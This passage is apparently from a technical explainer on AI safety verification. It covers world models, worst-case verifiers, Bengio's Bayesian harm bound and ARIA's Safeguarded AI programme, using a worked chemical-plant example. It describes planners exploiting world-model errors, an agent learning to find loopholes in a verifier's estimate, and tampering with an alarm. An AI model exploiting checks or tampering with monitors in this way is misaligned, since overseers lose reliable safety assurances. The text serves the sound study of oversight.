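The checks also have to be independent. Three hundred consecutive predictions from a single drive may all concern the same road and weather, and provide little more evidence than a few separate drives. The limit holds only for the model the engineers audited. If they retrain it, they need 300 new checks, because both its errors and the planner's choices may have changed.

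## What follows for a world model used to verify safety?

A random audit puts an upper bound on a model's failure rate only for plans chosen the way the audit chose them. This restriction matters most when a system may act only on plans that pass a check against the model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes such a check for AI systems that could do serious harm. The check combines a world model, a safety specification that states mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that tests whether the AI's actions meet the specification. The verifier produces a proof or an upper bound on the probability of a violation, and either result holds only relative to the world model.

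The formal definition lets the world model return a set of probability distributions for each situation and action, which allows for uncertainty that nobody can sensibly express as a single probability. For example, the model can list everything a human operator might do instead of predicting what the operator will do, and the verifier then checks the specification against each possibility. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A trained black-box simulator, like most of the neural networks discussed so far, is at level 1. Causal models that human experts have fully audited are at level 3, and models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws are at level 4.

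The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on tools for this kind of verification, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. It originally planned to train specialised AI systems and demonstrate them on physical systems. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that it cancelled the training work in late 2025 because it expected general-purpose models to gain many of the same abilities soon. ARIA later dropped a planned funding call for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity.

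Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 thesis, still lists industrial process control as a possible application, but the programme is due to end in 2027. ARIA attributes these changes to the pace of AI progress, so they are not evidence of whether checking a physical plant against a world model works.

### Best case and worst case over the same set

Let *h*(π, *M*) be the probability of harm from following plan π if the model *M* were true. A worst-case verifier approves π if

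highest *h*(π, *M*) over *M* in *C* ≤ *r*,

where *C* is the confidence set and *r* is the largest acceptable risk. Optimistic exploration searches the same set for the highest value *V*(π, *M*). Under coverage, the true model is one of those the verifier considers, so the true risk of an approved plan is at most *r*. The optimistic guarantee depends on coverage in the same way. If the set excludes the truth, the optimist may never try the best plan, and the verifier may approve a dangerous one.

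The verifier can tolerate some failures of coverage. It approves a plan whose true risk is above *r* only if every model in the set underestimates that risk, so one sufficiently pessimistic model is enough to block the plan. But the set needs such a model for every dangerous plan the planner might propose, and the planner may favour dangerous plans because settings that increase output often strain the equipment.

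An optimistic agent's trials narrow its set of plausible models, but a verifier refuses uncertain plans, so the uncertainty remains unless someone collects data elsewhere. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) suggests using a shrinking safety margin as a signal to collect more data or refine the model. It also points to existing methods that accept a new policy only if it is an improvement under every plausible model, but these methods need a lot of data and do not scale to large problems.

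### Four errors in a plant controller

Suppose a chemical plant makes 1,000 batches a year. The main danger is a runaway reaction, in which heat builds up faster than the cooling system can remove it. The specification allows a risk of 1 in 1,000,000 per batch, or about 1 in 1,000 per year. A planner proposes the approved recipe with the highest predicted output.

| Recipe | Output per batch | Energy per tonne | Highest risk under any model in the set | True risk in a sound vessel |
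|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10 tonnes | 1.0 MWh | 1 in 2,000,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 |
| Hot | 12 tonnes | 1.2 MWh | 1 in 2,000,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Cold | 7 tonnes | 0.6 MWh | 1 in 2,000,000 | 1 in 500 |
| High-pressure | 14 tonnes | 0.9 MWh | 1 in 20 | 1 in 10,000,000 |

The models rate the hot recipe as safe although it is hazardous, and the planner chooses it at once because it has the highest output of the three approved recipes. Unless instruments pick up early signs of trouble, only a runaway reveals the error, and there is an 86% chance of at least one in the first year. A runaway would be clear evidence that the models are wrong, since every model in the set puts the chance of one within 500 batches at no more than 1 in 4,000. Retraining can then correct the error, but the plant may already have lost its reactor and people may have died.

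Delgrange describes a similar error in a warehouse. A delivery robot trained mostly in the main corridor finds a shortcut that its model predicts is safe, but forklifts use the shortcut and the training data did not include them.

The cold recipe is just as dangerous, because unreacted material builds up at low temperature and can later react all at once. But it produces only 7 tonnes, so a planner rewarded for output never chooses it. The plant collects no data on it and suffers no harm from it, so nothing in the plant's records distinguishes it from a safe recipe.

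The error is reversed for the high-pressure recipe, which is safe but which the worst-case model predicts to be dangerous. The planner would choose this recipe, but the verifier rejects it, so the plant's operation never reveals the error. Using the standard recipe instead reduces output by 4,000 tonnes a year. If some model in the set gives the correct low risk, this is an admitted error of the kind that optimistic exploration normally corrects by trying the action. But trying this recipe might carry a 1 in 20 chance of destroying the reactor.

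No candidate model can represent the fourth hazard. An impurity in the raw material slowly corrodes the vessel, and the models have no variable for the vessel's wall thickness. This hazard arises whichever recipe the planner runs. If one recipe corrodes the wall faster but yields slightly more, the planner prefers it, because no model includes a penalty for corrosion.

A worker can easily find this error by measuring the wall. Temperature readings might also drift from the predictions as the wall thins, but retraining could hide the problem by adjusting another quantity, such as the assumed strength of the cooling. If nobody investigates, the vessel may rupture. Formally verified software has the same weakness. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

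### When the goal or the planner changes

Suppose engineers correct the model's risk estimate for the hot recipe after an accident. The verifier then rejects that recipe, and the planner switches to the standard one, which performs as predicted. Further rounds of planning and retraining find no more exploits.

Then energy prices rise, and the managers tell the planner to minimise energy use per tonne. The cold recipe now scores best among the approved recipes. The model and the plant have not changed, but each batch now has a 1 in 500 chance of a runaway.

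A better search can have the same effect without a change of goal. Suppose the first planner considered only recipes that hold one temperature throughout, and its replacement can vary the temperature during a batch. The new planner finds a recipe that loads extra material while the vessel is cold and then warms it up, for a predicted 11 tonnes. This beats the standard recipe, but the plan passes through the conditions that make the cold recipe dangerous.

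A loop that has stopped finding exploits has therefore tested the model only against one planner pursuing one goal. Suppose the verifier approves 10,000 recipes, of which 50 are dangerous. If the planner were equally likely to choose any approved recipe for each new goal, it would have a 0.5% chance of choosing a dangerous one. Over 100 unrelated goals, the chance of choosing a dangerous recipe at least once would be 39%. The risk is higher if the errors that hide a danger also make the recipe look more productive. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that, with no limit on the search, nearly every model that ranks plans wrongly is exploitable.

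Before they rely on the model, engineers can run the loop with many goals and several planners, which turns some harmless errors into exploits while tests are still inexpensive. They can also limit how hard the planner searches. Dalrymple and colleagues require safety specifications to be bounded, so that a system can satisfy one completely and gains nothing by optimising it further. The plant's production target could be bounded in the same way. If the planner's target is only 10 tonnes per batch, the hot recipe scores no better than the standard one, although the planner may still choose it by chance.

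### Trials in a test rig or a simulator

Guarantees like the one for UCRL2 assume that the learner can recover from a bad trial. A learner cannot recover from destroying a reactor, so optimistic trials of possible hazards belong in a test rig, such as a small reactor behind a blast wall, or in a simulator that engineers have good reason to trust.

Optimism works well there for the high-pressure recipe. The most favourable model in the set predicts 14 tonnes at almost no risk, so the recipe is an obvious one to test. Counting runaways would take far too long, because showing with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1 in 1,000,000 requires about three million batches without a runaway. But engineers can measure the quantities that differ between the models, such as the heat the reaction releases at high pressure. A few good measurements might exclude every model that gives a risk of 1 in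 20.

Optimism does not help with the cold recipe even in the rig, because a planner rewarded for output does not try that recipe there either. A planner rewarded for causing runaways would choose the high-pressure recipe instead, because every model in the set predicts that the cold recipe is safe. The idea of testing the cold recipe has to come from outside the set, for example from random trials, reports of accidents at other plants, or a chemist who suspects that unreacted material could build up.

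A physical rig can contain hazards that nobody has written down. If it uses the same raw material as the plant for long enough, its vessel will corrode even if no model includes corrosion. Short tests in a new vessel would miss this. A rig's small size can also make its results misleading. A vessel one-tenth as wide and one-tenth as tall as the plant's has ten times as much cooling surface per litre, so a recipe that stays cool in the rig may overheat in the plant.

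A simulator contains only the effects that its designers built in or that it learned from its training data. In the survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish simulators built from physical equations, for which the conditions of validity can be stated, from learned ones, which depend on their data and on how well they generalise. They warn that a model's evaluations of behaviour are worth less if the model is not independent of the system it evaluates, because shared data or internal representations can make both fail together.

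Suppose the world model misses one hazard in 100, and so does the simulator. If they fail independently, one hazard in 10,000 gets past both, but if they make the same mistakes, the simulator adds nothing and one in 100 gets through. Even if the simulator shares only a tenth of the model's misses and fails independently on the rest, about one hazard in 920 gets past both, almost eleven times as many as with full independence. The planner then searches among the plans that passed, so it may find ones with hazards that both missed.

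Evidence from programs that control robots supports this caution. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reviews checks used in place of physical trials and reports that analysing the code, or checking only that it runs, overstates how well programs work in the physical world.

### A Bayesian bound on harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, ask how a verifier could put an upper bound on the true risk of an action without first trying dangerous actions. Their system assigns a prior probability to each theory in a list and updates these probabilities as data arrive. Each theory is a world model that also gives the probability of harm. The average predicted harm over all the theories could be low even when an improbable theory correctly predicts harm, so the system instead looks for a theory that predicts a high risk of harm but is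 still plausible.

To define "plausible", they rank the theories from most to least probable and choose a number α between 0 and 1. A theory passes if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. Let *P*(*M*⋆) be the prior probability of the true theory. If α < δ · *P*(*M*⋆), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for every action,

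true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any plausible theory.

The proof uses the reciprocal of the true theory's current probability. If that theory generates the data, this reciprocal does not rise on average, so the chance that it ever grows to 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, the probability of the true theory never falls below δ · *P*(*M*⋆), which is more than α. Since the combined probability of any group of theories is at most 1, the true theory then always passes the test, which means the set of plausible theories has coverage.

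The result does not require independent data, so it still applies when a planner chooses the actions. A second bound in the paper does assume independent data. Under this bound, the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm eventually gives an upper limit on the true risk, but the bound does not specify how much data this takes.

Suppose three theories about the hot recipe remain.

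| Theory | Current probability | Risk of a runaway |
|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 1 in 10,000,000 |
| Second | 9% | 1 in 2,000,000 |
| Third | 1% | 1 in 500 |

With α = 0.05, the third theory fails the test and the verifier approves the recipe. This is less cautious than averaging, which gives a risk of about 1 in 50,000 and would lead to a refusal. With α = 0.005, the third theory passes, the worst-case risk is 1 in 500, and the verifier refuses. The bound holds with 95% confidence at α = 0.005 only if the true theory's prior probability was above 10%, and at α = 0.05 no prior is high enough.

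The designer cannot check this condition, because nobody knows which theory is true. If the true theory's prior probability is one in a billion, 95% confidence requires α to be below 5 × 10⁻¹¹, and the verifier has to consider theories that are almost certainly false. A risk limit of 1 in 1,000,000 also requires much more than 95% confidence, since a 5% chance that the bound fails is 50,000 times as large as that limit.

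If the true theory has a positive prior and α is small enough, the verifier will probably refuse the hot and cold recipes before anyone tries them. The drawback is more refusals like that of the high-pressure recipe. The bound does not protect against corrosion, because a theory that nobody can express has a prior probability of zero. Bengio and colleagues point out that the probabilities can still concentrate on the theories closest to the truth. But those theories may be wrong about the risk of a rupture.

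The experiment tested the method on a simulated device with ten options. The agent had to learn which features of an option raised the reward, but the device exploded if the reward went above a threshold. This setup imitates a business whose profits conflict with safety. Each setting had 10,000 runs of up to 25 steps.

The verifier refused almost everything when α was close to 0, so there were few explosions but little reward, while at values close to 1 it refused little and explosions were frequent. Values in between did about as well as averaging over all the theories, sometimes with more explosions and sometimes with fewer. When α was large, the verifier usually underestimated the risk of options with a 50% chance of causing an explosion, even though across all options it overestimated risk more often than was theoretically guaranteed.

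The test was favourable in one respect, because the true theory was always among the 1,024 that the agent considered, and all of them started with equal probability. Even so, 95% confidence would have required α below about 0.00005. The results therefore show what the agent loses by being cautious, but they do not cover misspecification, where the true theory is not among those considered.

The paper lists further problems to solve before anyone can use the bound. A neural network would have to estimate the probabilities, and its errors could invalidate the bound. The agent proposing actions might also learn to find loopholes in that estimate, which would be another case of model exploitation, this time against the verifier.

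The record of past harm can be wrong too. One theory may predict runaways while another predicts only what the alarm records. The two agree as long as the alarm works, so the verifier cannot tell from the data which one to use. If α is small enough, the verifier keeps both. It can then avoid even a first case of tampering with the alarm, provided the theory that predicts runaways also counts tampering as harm.

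In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop this approach for a system that answers questions in natural language. A guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted risk of harm too much. They argue that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that underestimates harm in a coordinated way across many answers.

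This safety argument is relative to what an ideal Bayesian reasoner would believe given the data, so it does not cover mistakes that result from too little data. Judging the cold recipe safe would be such a mistake if no record showed its danger. The proposal also forbids training on the consequences of the predictor's own deployed answers. Taken literally, this rules out the simplest repair loop, in which engineers retrain a model on the results of the plans it approved.

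An agent can also lose less to caution by asking for help. The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) hands control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty makes further optimisation look risky. The paper proves that the agent's own policy will not cause any given event with a short description until a mentor has caused it, and that the agent's regret relative to the best mentor grows more slowly than time. But if no mentor ever uses the high-pressure recipe, the agent can match the best mentor without discovering that the recipe is safe. The agent also relies on a universal prior, and the paper leaves versions that a computer could run for future work.

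### How much is a conditional guarantee worth?

Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by pointing out that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world. A formal world model makes those assumptions explicit, so a regulator can challenge them. In the plant, an outside chemist who read the list of variables could ask why it left out the vessel wall's thickness. An engineer who relies on a long record of safe operation also assumes that the thickness can be left out, but doesn't write that assumption down.

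They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is weaker, because the AI may contain an accurate model while the verifier has a worse one. They acknowledge that a model of human behaviour may have to give up some accuracy to remain understandable. They propose letting the model allow for a range of behaviour, which makes confident errors less likely but leads the verifier to refuse more plans.

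A guarantee can also allow for some doubt about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe in the model meets the specification for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. With ε = 0.1%, this lower bound is only 37% for a year of 1,000 batches. The error bound ε must hold for the plans the planner chooses.

Dalrymple and colleagues compare their proposal to bridge building. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. This is good evidence for explicit models, but the loads on a bridge are not chosen to exploit its designers' errors.

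Partial guarantees can be useful even if nobody ever models the whole world. Ammann cites an earlier American programme that tested formally verified software, including the core of an operating system, on a helicopter and other real systems. The software withstood sustained attacks by testers. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) concludes that formal verification cannot eliminate all risks but can secure a substantial share of vulnerable components. In the plant, engineers might prove that no command from the planner can switch off the emergency cooling. That proof needs a model of the control electronics but not of the chemistry, so it would still hold if the models were wrong about the hot recipe.

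Other objections concern the verifier and the specification. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that some limits on verification are fundamental, building on work by Gödel and Chaitin on what formal systems can prove. A verifier that approves only what it can prove safe will then refuse some safe plans, which is a further drawback of caution. The problem with the hot recipe is different, because a correct proof relies on a wrong model.

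The specification can be wrong as well, and *When the World Is the Test Suite* notes that writing one is error-prone. If the plant's specification mentions only runaway reactions, a recipe that slowly leaks a toxic gas can satisfy it even if the world model is perfect.

Explicit predictions also make some failures detectable. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend comparing observations with the world model while the system runs, and switching to a trustworthy backup controller if they don't match. For the hot recipe, this could turn an accident into a near miss if the temperature departs from the predictions early enough for the backup to cool the reactor. The same applies to the cold recipe, but only once a planner starts using it. Monitoring provides no data on the high-pressure recipe, because the plant never runs it. It detects corrosion only if the thinning wall affects something that the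 sensors measure and the models predict.

The backup also has to keep working when the main model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues, in their self-driving car example, give the backup a simpler safety specification and a world model with weaker assumptions. They also suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe state. The end of that period would be a natural time to measure the plant's vessel wall, and a change of goal or planner would be a good reason to end the period early.
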